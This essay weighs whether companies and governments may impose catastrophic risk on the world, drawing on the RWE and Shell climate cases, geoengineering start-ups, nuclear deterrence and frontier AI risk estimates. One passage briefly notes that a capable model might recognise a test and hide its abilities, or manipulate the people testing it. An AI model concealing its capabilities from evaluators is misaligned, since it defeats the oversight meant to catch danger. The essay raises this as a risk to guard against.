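A German court has considered whether a large emitter can escape liability because many others also emit. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, below a lake that melting glaciers are filling. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE, arguing that its emissions had increased the danger of a flood. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that RWE was responsible for about 0.38% of greenhouse gas emissions since the Industrial Revolution. Lliuya therefore asked the company to pay 0.38% of the cost of protecting his property, or about €17,000.

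RWE argued that its share of emissions was too small to matter. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this argument in May 2025. It reasoned that when many parties contribute to a harm, courts must compare each contribution with the others and not just with the total, and that RWE was a major emitter by that standard. The judges also held that a company of RWE's size had a duty to keep up with the science, and so could have known since the mid-1960s that burning coal might melt glaciers.

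RWE had also pointed out that its emissions were legal and that it had government permits. The court replied that a state permit doesn't oblige a third party to tolerate a serious and imminent threat to their property. This is close to a direct answer to the argument from precedent, because it means a government can allow an activity without taking away the claims of the people it endangers.

Lliuya still lost, because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at 1%, which the judges considered too low to count as an imminent threat. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) adds that the experts expected such a flood to be at most 20 centimetres deep and not to damage the building's structure. Lliuya's own expert thought that warming rock on the slopes above the lake raised the chance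 to between 10% and 20%.

Campaigners treated the judgment as a breakthrough, while RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) said that the campaigners' attempt to create a precedent had failed. RWE has a point, since the judges didn't need to decide liability to dismiss the claim, and other courts are free to disagree. But the judges gave detailed reasons, which future claimants can use. Their treatment of a 1% risk is less useful as a guide to global dangers, because it may be sensible to ignore a 1% chance of a shallow flood in one house but not a 1% chance of killing everyone.

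### What changes when the authors are few

The obvious difference is how much of the risk each contributor creates. Toby Ord estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance that climate change will destroy humanity's potential. Even if that meant killing all eight billion people, an American with a one two-billionth share of the risk would be responsible for only 0.004 expected deaths. A company that raised the chance of the same outcome by one percentage point would be responsible for 80 million, so it could not defend itself by saying that its contribution was tiny.

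If only one party creates a risk, it can also end the risk by stopping. Brookhaven could have ended any risk from its collider by leaving it switched off. One of a few parties usually can't do this alone. Britain could scrap its warheads, but the American and Russian arsenals would remain. Still, a few parties can negotiate with one another, which billions of drivers can't do. The pause in flu experiments in 2012 needed only a small number of researchers to sign. Stopping is also usually less of a hardship for an organisation than for a household. A company that stopped training larger AI models would lose money and perhaps its lead, but its engineers could find other work.

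Knowing about a risk makes creating it more blameworthy, although it doesn't change the danger to the victims. Most drivers now know that emissions warm the planet, but large contributors to a risk can find out much more about it than small ones can. No one expects commuters to research climate change in depth, but the Hamm court expected a power company to read the scientific literature. The head of Anthropic has given his own numerical estimate of the danger of AI, so his company could hardly claim that it didn't know.

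When only a few people create a risk, they often gain a lot from it privately, as the quarry owner above the imaginary town does, but not always. The collider physicists were few and stood to make little money, and oil companies share the benefits of their product with billions of customers. A large gain counts against the people who create a risk mainly because they can use it to pay for precautions and compensation that poorer people couldn't afford. It also gives others reason to distrust their estimate of the danger.

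### If a rival would do it anyway

AI companies in a race can also reply that they make little difference, because a rival would carry on without them. This resembles the small emitter's excuse, but *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) distinguishes two reasons an act may make no difference. Its effect may be tiny, or it may have a large effect that someone else would have caused anyway by doing the same thing.

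Venkatesh illustrates this with Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons but knows that another chemist will take the job if he refuses. If the replacement is certain and would do equivalent work, George's refusal has no expected effect on the weapons, so Broome's reasoning about expected harm gives him no reason to refuse.

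Emitters can also use the excuse that if they cut back, someone else would emit instead. Under a scheme that caps total emissions and lets companies trade permits, a person who flies less may free a permit for somebody else. Venkatesh thinks such effects are probably partial, so saving a tonne still cuts the world's emissions, but by less than a tonne. An appeal court in The Hague accepted similar reasoning in November 2024. It declined to order Shell to cut the emissions from its products by a fixed percentage, partly because Shell could comply by giving up its trade in other companies' fuel, which a competitor would then take over.

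For a company in a race, the excuse depends on some numbers. Suppose that there is no danger unless someone builds the system. The risk the company adds by carrying on is then

added risk = r − s × r′

where r is the chance of catastrophe if the company builds it, s is the chance that a rival will do so if the company stops, and r′ is the chance of catastrophe if the rival does.

If r and r′ are both 10% and s is 90%, the company adds one percentage point of risk, or 80 million expected deaths. The same 90% discount would reduce the Sunday driver's chance of killing someone from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 3 million, about the same as the risk of a fatal crash. So the discount nearly excuses the driver, but the company's expected harm is still enormous. The company would have to be about 99.99999% sure of being replaced to get below the 120 expected deaths that Kent objected to in the collider case.

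The company's case for continuing is stronger if its rival is more reckless. If r′ is 12%, the added risk is 10% − 10.8% = −0.8%, so the world is slightly safer if the company carries on. This is the most serious argument for staying in the race, and it may sometimes be correct. But it relies on the company's own judgment that it is more careful than its rivals, which can't be true of every company in the race. By staying in, a company may also push its rivals to hurry, in which case it causes part of the danger it attributes to them.

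If the rival needs two years to catch up, stopping also gives everyone else two years to work on safety or pass a law. *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* similarly argues that cutting emissions slows warming and so gives people more time to adapt.

Even perfect replaceability excuses a company only for refusing to stop alone, not for refusing to join an agreement under which every company would stop. Suppose five companies are each certain that the other four would go on. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, yet together they create the entire risk, like the torturers who jointly cause agony that none of them perceptibly worsens. Venkatesh sees the same pattern in the clothing industry, where a factory owner who pays workers properly may lose the business to one who doesn't, and suspects that the solution has to be political and collective.

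Replaceability also matters less to people who think victims have claims against whoever harms them. A hired killer can't escape blame by showing that the client had a second killer waiting. Williams used George's case to argue that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, which they can't set aside just because somebody else would do it instead.

The fact that someone else would create the risk anyway can still excuse a person, provided that the replacement is nearly certain, would come as soon and be at least as dangerous, and that the person supports measures that would stop everyone. A commuter who has to drive and votes for better buses can easily use this excuse, because a mistake about these conditions would do very little harm. An AI company has to show that the same conditions hold when a small mistake about its rivals could kill millions of people.

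## Does a state have more right than a company to endanger everyone?

An AI company that stays in a race because its rivals are more reckless is reasoning much as a nuclear-armed government does about its enemies. But the government also has a duty to protect its citizens, and in a democracy they elected it, whereas only shareholders choose a company's directors. If these differences give states a right that companies lack, nuclear deterrence could be permissible without being a precedent for private AI development.

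### What a state can claim

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government would live in constant fear of one another, so each has reason to authorise a sovereign to keep the peace and fight their enemies. The sovereign's powers are enormous, but subjects must obey only as long as the sovereign can protect them. John Locke added that nobody can give a government more power than they have themselves. People may defend themselves, so they can authorise a government to defend them, but they can't give it a right to kill whomever it pleases because they have no such right themselves.

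Hobbes's argument doesn't depend on elections, so it would apply to the Chinese government as well as the French one if both kept their people safe. Democratic theorists require more than safety. The philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the fact that people who live together disagree about what is fair and tend to favour their own interests without noticing. An equal vote settles such disagreements, and everyone can see that it treats them as equals. Someone who ignores the result puts their own judgment above everybody else's. By this reasoning, a company wrongs people if it decides alone to accept a 5% chance of catastrophe, even if its estimate is correct, because they were entitled to a say.

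Elections also give leaders a reason to care about the people they endanger, which a company's owners may lack. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of killing eight billion people. At $10 million a death, the figure used for the imaginary town, the expected loss is $800 trillion. But shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so their expected financial loss is $1 billion, and a project expected to earn them more than that would look profitable. The prospect of their own deaths would give some of them pause. A government's leaders don't pay for the damage either, but many of the people they endanger can vote them out beforehand.

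Companies are easier to hold to account than states in one respect. A court can usually hear a case against a company without the company's permission, whereas Britain could protect itself from another lawsuit like the Marshall Islands' by changing the terms on which it agrees to be sued.

### Where a state's authority stops

Locke argued that people can't give a government rights they don't have themselves, and this limit matters most when a state endangers people in other countries. A French voter has no right to expose a Zambian farmer to famine, so neither one voter nor millions can give the French president that right. French voters do have a right of self-defence, which may sometimes justify endangering bystanders. But that justification comes from the threat they face, so it would be equally strong or weak if France had never held an election.

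Many democratic theorists think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what people decide, which depends on who gets to vote. He proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for most subjects means nearly everyone on Earth. He accepted that this was impractical and considered second-best arrangements, such as limiting what states may do to outsiders or making states compensate the outsiders they harm.

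Goodin's conclusion is most plausible for global catastrophes, because we know in advance that they could affect everyone, and everyone has roughly the same thing to lose. It is less plausible for a matter like French school holidays, on which a worldwide vote would be absurd.

In 2008 Arash Abizadeh, another political theorist, defended the narrower principle that a state must justify its coercion, including its threats of force, to everyone it coerces, and must give them a say. His example was border control, which coerces foreigners. Nuclear deterrence seems to fit too, since it threatens one country's people to control what their government does. Russians and Americans would then each have a claim to a say over the other country's weapons. But nobody is threatening Zambians to make them do anything, so Abizadeh's principle probably doesn't cover them, while Goodin's does.

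No electorate includes young children or people who haven't been born, though courts can protect them to some extent. Verfassungsblog's *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (2026) describes a 2021 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court held that lawmakers may not shift a disproportionate burden of cutting emissions onto later generations. The ruling limits what today's voters can do to future Germans, but it doesn't show that future Germans have authorised those voters' decisions.

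A state therefore has much more authority than a company over risks that stay within its borders. Its elections give it no authority over people elsewhere, though it may still have a better reason than a company for endangering them.

### Decisions that voters never make

Even at home, voters have little control over the use of nuclear weapons. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Officers check that the order is genuine, but they don't assess whether it is wise. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that this has taken away Americans' power to consent to war. Their constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a conventional war needs huge numbers of soldiers, who can refuse to fight, but a president could start a nuclear war with the help of very few people. Scarry concludes that the weapons are incompatible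 with government by consent.

The usual argument for letting the president alone order a nuclear strike is that Russian missiles could arrive in half an hour or less, so Congress would have no time to meet. That is a fair reason to let one person decide whether to retaliate, but not to let one person strike first. Since 2016 some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike, but Congress has never passed their bill.

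Scarry probably blames nuclear weapons too much for Congress's loss of control over war. Congress last declared war in 1942, and presidents have since fought several large conventional wars without a declaration. Launch authority is hardly ever at stake in an election, which weakens the possible defense that Americans know about the president's authority when they vote.

Citizens of some other nuclear-armed states have even less control. Chinese and North Korean citizens have no vote that could remove their leaders, and Russian elections offer little chance of doing so. These three governments own roughly half of the world's nuclear warheads. They can appeal to Hobbes's argument from protection, but not to Christiano's argument from equal votes. A closely supervised company in a democracy might well answer to more people than North Korea's government does.

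Some people who study or build dangerous technologies might reply that they understand the risks better than voters do. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to similar confidence among scholars of existential risk, usually defined as the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. They argue that the field's most influential approach rests on three unusual beliefs: that people should explore becoming more than human, that a universe with more happy lives is better, and that the far future usually matters most. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe under the approach's original definition.

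Someone who accepts that definition has a reason to risk a great deal for advanced AI, while someone content with the billion years does not. Cremer and Kemp point out that Toby Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the coming century, yet recommends research on making it safe rather than delaying or stopping it. They think it is dangerous to give a tiny minority special influence over humanity's fate, particularly one clustered in a few rich universities and the San Francisco Bay Area, with billionaires funding much of its work.

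Their evidence about what everyone else believes is limited. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of respondents were men. They acknowledge that an unrepresentative view can be true, but their objection doesn't depend on the scholars being wrong. A physicist can estimate how likely a collider is to make a strangelet, but has no special knowledge of how much danger other people should accept for the sake of physics. The same is true of a company's founders and a general's planning staff.

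### What Shell owes

Dutch judges have considered what a company owes people who never agreed to the danger it helps create. The environmental group Milieudefensie and several allies sued Shell, and the Hague District Court (2021) ordered the company to cut its group's emissions by a net 45% from their 2019 level by 2030. The order also covered emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel.

The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) cancelled the order but held that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, even where no statute spells it out. Dutch law requires people and companies to meet an unwritten standard of care, which the judges interpreted using human rights and international guidelines that Shell had endorsed. They considered how serious the danger is, how much a company has contributed to it and how much it can do about it. Shell has been a major seller of fossil fuels for more than a century,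 so the judges expected more of it than of most companies.

But the judges would not attach a number to it. Shell already planned to cut emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys by 48% from their 2019 level, more than Milieudefensie was asking for, so the judges saw no need to order a cut in those. It was harder to set a figure for emissions from Shell's customers, because the 45% figure is a global average and some industries and countries have to cut faster than others. And if Shell sells gas to a factory that used to burn coal, Shell's reported emissions rise while the world's may fall.

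The judges also looked for a figure specific to oil and gas, but the estimates put before them ranged from cuts of about 29% to 52% for oil by 2030. They declined to base a legal limit for one company on disputed forecasts. They also argued, as discussed earlier, that other traders could sell the fuel Shell stopped reselling.

Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. According to the group's account of the hearing (Milieudefensie, 2026), its lawyer, Roger Cox, said that whether a duty exists can't be separated from what it requires. He warned that if Shell could carry on unhindered, society would have created private bodies "more destructive than states" that nobody could control. Shell maintains that the appeal court was right. In *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, Roessingh, Hinse and van der Rijt (2026), lawyers at a Dutch firm, expect a judgment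 in the second or third quarter of 2027.

Cox is right that a duty with no content would be worthless, but a duty can have content without specifying a percentage. The appeal judges said that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty of care, though they didn't have to decide the question. Milieudefensie relied on this remark when it brought a second case in May 2026, asking a court to stop Shell from producing oil and gas from fields it decided to develop after 1 January 2022.

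Roessingh and colleagues object that scientists have described hundreds of paths for cutting emissions, and that making one of them a legal standard is a policy choice. This is a good reason to prefer that parliament make the choice. But if neither parliament nor the courts will choose, Shell does, and it has less right than either of them to decide for everyone.

The appeal court wrote that companies like Shell owe their duty to the other inhabitants of the earth. But the district court had allowed Milieudefensie to sue only for residents of the Netherlands and the Wadden Sea region, because the interests of the whole world's population differ too much from place to place to be combined in one case. So the Zambian farmer may be owed the duty, but nobody in court represented him or her.

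### Companies that want to dim the sun

Solar geoengineering companies want to change the climate on purpose, whereas Shell changes it as a side effect of selling fuel. They propose putting particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did, cooling the world for a year or two. The particles might also damage the ozone layer and shift rainfall. If someone kept up a large programme for decades and then stopped, the warming it had held back would occur within years.

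In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons in Mexico containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide. The company sells "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but in January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban such experiments, complaining that nobody had notified it or obtained its consent. Make Sunsets continued in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company in April 2025, and Florida made geoengineering a crime that summer.

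Stardust Solutions is a bigger operation, led by former Israeli government physicists. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million since 2023 and hopes to make billions by spraying tiny specks of silica. Its chief executive says it won't deploy the technology until governments authorise it, according to Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*.

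That is a much better policy than launching first and dealing with objections afterward. But Stardust also has a lot of influence over the conditions for its own approval. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Stardust published 14 pages of safety guidelines in April because few public rules existed. DW reports that the company is seeking a patent on its particle and has worked with a law firm to lobby the American government. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the company wants governments as its customers. Because Stardust earns money only if governments decide to dim the sun, it is a poor source of advice on that decision.

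Politico's *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun* reports that Janos Pasztor, a former climate adviser to the UN secretary-general, fears a billionaire with close ties to one government might try geoengineering without consulting the rest of the world. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) describes research that found rogue players unlikely to take control of the earth's temperature. If that is right, the more realistic danger is a company backed by a powerful state.

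Much of the discussion about solar geoengineering is happening in private. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes a former UN official who says that American and European policymakers are considering the technology but won't yet say so publicly. *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) describes a gathering of researchers, advocates and funders. People can't object to a decision they don't know is coming, although confidential talks are normal at an early stage.

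### What a licence can transfer

If the American government licensed Stardust to cool the planet, the licence could, by Locke's rule, pass on only the authority that the government has. It could give Stardust considerable authority to put Americans at risk, because they can vote for a president who would revoke the licence, but no authority to put Zambians at risk, because they have no vote in American elections.

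Other governments have already objected to geoengineering, and an American licence would hardly cancel their objections. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which include nearly every state but not the United States, adopted a non-binding decision against geoengineering on any significant scale until there was enough science to justify it. In 2023 African environment ministers, whose conference includes Zambia, called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering.

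Even within one country, courts disagree about how much a licence protects a company. The Hamm court did not accept RWE's permits as a defence. But in March 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a request by three directors of an environmental group to stop BMW and Mercedes-Benz from selling petrol and diesel cars after October 2030. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *No right to early combustion engine phase-out* (2026), the judges held that a court could not impose any extra duty on the carmakers because they were obeying European rules on emissions from new cars.

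The Dutch appeal judges had reached the opposite conclusion about Shell, because lawmakers never said that obeying the existing climate rules was enough. But the two rulings differ less than they seem to. According to Verfassungsblog, the German claimants argued that the carmakers' emissions would force the government to restrict everyone's freedom later, rather than complaining of floods or heat. The German judges replied that only the legislature is responsible for its future laws, but they also accepted that a company's duties can sometimes go further than regulations require.

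The Dutch district court's treatment of emission permits suggests a sensible rule: a licence protects a company only against objections that the government had the authority to weigh and did weigh. In 2021 the court held that Shell could rely on its European permits for the emissions they covered, because it was entitled to assume that the authorities had properly weighed the interests involved. But Milieudefensie estimated that the permits covered less than 8% of Shell's worldwide emissions.

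Governments don't always do the weighing properly. On 13 November 2026 Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three oilfields, so any company relying on them had less legal permission than it thought. In *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, Green (2026) examines what the judgment requires of environmental assessments for such projects and finds both advances and setbacks for democratic accountability.

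Space law protects foreigners better. Under a 1967 treaty, a state must authorise and supervise its companies' activities in space and is internationally responsible for them. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object, or whose territory is used for the launch, is liable for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid Canada C$3 million, about half of what Canada had asked for. A government that licenses a company's launch is therefore answerable to other countries if the launch causes damage there, and the licence gives the company no right to cause it.

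Similar rules for geoengineering would at least make governments think before issuing a licence, but compensation would be no help after extinction. A licence from one government for work that risked extinction would still be useful, because it could let that government inspect the work and stop it. However, most of the people exposed to the risk would have given no authority to either the company or the government.

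### When the state takes over

The history of nuclear weapons is a warning against concluding, as some people do, that governments should develop a technology themselves if it is dangerous enough. The American government built the first atomic bombs in secret, and in 1946 it proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. It wanted inspections in place before it gave up its own bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. The talks failed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads. Companies made many of the parts, but they would never have built so many warheads without governments to buy them.

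States can also hide their mistakes more easily than companies can. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the leak until 1992. A private laboratory might also have tried to hide such a leak, but it would have had no power to order the police to help.

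Powerful AI could make this worse. Scarry observes that conventional war depends on soldiers' cooperation. Repression does too, since dictators have fallen when soldiers and officials stopped obeying them. A government with machines that could do their work would have less to fear from their refusal. The same is true of a company with such machines, and it would start with fewer constitutional limits.

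Keeping a technology in private hands doesn't prevent an arms race. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that both states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage, and that regulation has not kept up. A government that sees a foreign company gaining such an advantage may treat the company's work as a foreign government's project, even if its shareholders deny it.

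States have one advantage over companies, the ability to make binding agreements with one another and enforce them at home. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of those 70,000 warheads, and over the following decades Washington and Moscow got rid of most of them, partly under treaties with inspections. The ability to make and enforce such agreements gives states a stronger claim than companies to manage a danger to everyone, but only while they use it, and Washington and Moscow have let New START lapse without a successor.

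## Where does AI development differ from these cases?

AI development differs from the older risks in several ways, one of which is that AI companies can't sign arms treaties. The table compares frontier AI with the four kinds of danger discussed so far. Toby Ord's figures are for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The other figures are for different outcomes, such as a pandemic or a civilisation-scale catastrophe, so only large differences between the figures are informative.

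| | Nuclear deterrence | Fossil fuel emissions | Particle colliders | Altered flu viruses | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 1 in 1,000 in a century (Ord) | 1 in 1,000 in a century (Ord) | Below 1 in 50 million over ten years (CERN group) | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year (Gryphon) | 1 in 10 in a century (Ord); 2% (Aaronson); 10–25% (Amodei) |
| Basis of the estimate | Near misses and judgment | Climate models, with guesswork about the extremes | Physical theory and cosmic rays | Laboratory accident records | Judgment |
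| Purpose | Preventing attack | Energy, food and transport | Knowledge | Knowledge, vaccines and early warnings | Useful products, profit and discovery |
| Who gains | Armed states and their allies | Nearly everyone, but rich countries most | Mainly physicists | Everyone, if it helps against pandemics | Owners and users, and perhaps everyone |
| Who decides | Nine governments | Billions of people, companies and governments | A laboratory and its funders | Scientists and their funders | A handful of companies and, increasingly, the US government |
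| Danger of stopping | Attack or blackmail, if one state disarms alone | Poverty, where people have no other energy | None | Less preparation for natural pandemics | Later cures, and perhaps a more reckless rival |
| Can anyone halt it? | Yes, by treaty and inspection | Yes, over decades | Yes, at once | Mostly, by cutting off funds | Yes for now, if a few companies act together |
| Law | Duty to negotiate disarmament; a ban among 75 states | Duty to prevent harm | Little beyond ordinary safety rules | Funding rules but no binding treaty | EU powers over models; improvised American controls |

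### How large is the risk?

Ord's estimates are the easiest to compare because he applied the same definition to all three dangers. In 2020 he estimated that AI was a hundred times more likely than either nuclear war or climate change to destroy humanity's potential. If that is even roughly right, a society's tolerance of a 1-in-1,000 risk does not show that it would accept a 1-in-10 risk from AI.

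These estimates are guesses, because nobody studying superhuman AI has evidence like the physicists' cosmic rays or the flu laboratories' accident records. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson jokes that he got his 2% by taking the geometric mean of what his most worried friends consider sane (about 50%) and what his other friends consider sane (about 0.1%). The exact calculation is √(0.5 × 0.001), or about 2.2%. It is hard to name a much better method.

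Some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger on purpose. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) points out that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and that the nuclear power industry always played down the chance of a disaster. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to distract politicians from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only they can control the technology they have made. In March 2023 some of these executives called for a moratorium on new language models and then ignored it.

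This may explain some of the talk, but it doesn't explain why people give up their jobs over it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The suspicion also doesn't excuse the companies, because executives who believe in a 10% risk are knowingly running it, and those who don't are misleading the public about a matter of life and death.

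The weak evidence about AI's danger makes developing it harder to justify, because nobody can set a low upper limit on the risk the way the collider physicists did. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and doubts that their present tests can do so. Testers can't try every situation that a model will meet, and a clever model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testing also requires somebody to use the model, which is risky if the model is good at manipulating people. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals to borrow a rule from nuclear power that would make developers show that certain risks stay below fixed limits. No AI company could meet a strict version of that rule today.

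### What might the risk buy?

Häggström lists three differences between the taxi driver who wants to jump the drawbridge and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. The taxi passengers know the odds, the stakes in the taxi are tiny by comparison, and the driver asks for the passengers' consent. Häggström argues that all three differences give Altman a stronger reason for restraint than the driver has.

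He is right about the odds and the need to ask, but with AI the possible benefits are larger too. For a passenger with 40 years to live, a 1% chance of death takes away about five months of expected life, which is far too much to lose for a gain of five minutes. But if AI cured enough diseases to give that passenger five extra years, the same 1% risk would be worth taking. So AI may have a justification that the taxi driver lacks, although even with that justification the driver would have to ask the passenger.

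Scott Aaronson has made the best-known case for accepting the risk. In *Should GPT exist?*, written in February 2023 while he was working on safety at OpenAI, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The answers he hoped for included a quantum theory of gravity and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics. He wrote that his own parameter might be as high as 0.02, or 2%. Aaronson originally described this as a risk he might accept for knowledge, whereas Häggström presents it as one accepted for AI's help against other dangers.

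Scott Aaronson has written that he might accept as much as a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions, a threshold he calls his "Faust parameter". If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, a 2% chance would amount to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson can choose that threshold for himself, but a farmer in Zambia may not want to risk their family's lives for a theory of quantum gravity. Curiosity is a poor justification for endangering other people, as it was in the flu experiments.

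In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at about the same or higher. He thought an existential catastrophe this century was much more than 2% likely even without AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. He therefore favoured going ahead with AI, but "with extreme caution".

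The argument that AI could lower humanity's total risk could in principle satisfy everyone, since everyone would benefit. By Aaronson's numbers, building AI would leave the total roughly unchanged or slightly lower. By Ord's, it would raise the total, because he puts all the dangers other than AI at less than 10% for the century. Even an AI that eliminated every one of them would not make up for a 10% risk of its own. Lipsitch and Galvani asked whether people could get the benefits of flu research more safely, and the argument for AI has to pass the same test. If weaker AI systems can help design vaccines and watch for outbreaks, their successes don't justify building a system that might kill everyone.

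### The cost of waiting

Refusing a technology can also kill people. Aaronson says the campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, sure that they were saving the world, helped to cause the climate crisis. They made reactors slower and more expensive to build, so countries burned more fossil fuel instead.

This warning is fair, and critics of AI should take it seriously. But the rest of the world was able to learn from Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident in history. A country could have built reactors, watched what happened and changed course. That ability to correct mistakes is a good reason to regret stopping nuclear power, but the case for pressing on with AI is much weaker because AI might allow only one mistake.

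About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year's delay would lead to roughly six million more deaths. A 0.075% chance of killing all eight billion people would cause the same number of deaths in expectation. So a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, removing a hundredth of it would be enough. But someone would need to use the year well, and the risk might increase if only the more reckless companies kept working.

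Adding up lives also hides who is harmed by the delay. A woman dying of cancer might lose her only chance of a cure, which is a far stronger objection than a healthy student has to an extra 1-in-1,300 chance of death. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time might side with her. But because her complaint is about slower medicine, it would count for much less against a pause that let medical research continue with existing AI.

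### How often may a company take the risk?

Even someone who accepts Aaronson's 2% risk has to say how often a company may take that risk. If every release of a new model carries a separate 2% risk, as Häggström asks us to imagine, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 82% after ten releases, 49% after 35 and 13% after a hundred. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, the risk from each release would have to be below about 1 in 1,700.

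Aaronson's figures were for AI development as a whole, and he never proposed accepting a 2% risk with each release. But companies decide about one model at a time, and no one is in charge of the total risk. Even if each company follows a rule that looks cautious for a single release, the combined risk to the world could be recklessly high.

The calculation treats each release as an independent risk, which overstates the danger from models that resemble earlier ones. Companies have released far more than 35 language models since 2023 and humanity has survived, so most of those models can't have carried anything like a 2% risk. As with nuclear war, past survival is some evidence that future risk is lower, but it is weaker evidence when the next model can do things that none of the earlier ones could.

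### Is AI like the bomb?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that a bomb is one kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments led the development of the bomb, while companies lead the development of AI. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, but it is hard to tell from outside what a piece of software is for. Hiroshima left governments with a shared idea of the danger of nuclear weapons, but they do not yet have one about AI.

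Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it gives people a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, shows them what has failed before and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. For instance, the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve the American lead. Anyone drafting an AI treaty can learn from that failure even if they don't think AI is much like nuclear weapons.

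Nuclear deterrence can offer useful lessons for AI, but the argument from precedent holds only if the two are similar enough to deserve the same verdict. Nearly every difference on the critics' list counts against that. The most important is probably purpose. Governments keep nuclear weapons to stop enemies from using theirs, whereas nobody needed ChatGPT as a defense against another chatbot.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology only for its worst and least reversible risks. It compares AI's effects on work with those of the Industrial Revolution, and AI's spread with that of the personal computer and the internet. This seems sensible, and it suggests that people could reasonably permit one use of AI and forbid another. A company that wants to sell translation software doesn't need the same justification as one that wants to build a machine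 more capable than any human.

Makrehchi also finds it reassuring that societies have eventually adapted to every past upheaval. But Makrehchi's examples include the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population, and a society's eventual adaptation is little comfort to the people who would die first. Makrehchi allows that AI's worst risks could be an exception, and warns that treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads so cheaply.

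### The careful company that has to build first

A state may justify nuclear deterrence by saying that it can't give up its weapons while its enemy keeps its own. AI companies would like to make a similar argument, that they have to build powerful AI first because a less careful rival otherwise will.

AI development resembles nuclear deterrence less than it seems to. A state that scraps its missiles still faces other states' existing missiles, but when a company stops developing AI, its rival hasn't yet built the dangerous system and might be persuaded or forced not to. Deterrence also succeeds when nobody fires, whereas the company's plan succeeds only if somebody builds the dangerous system.

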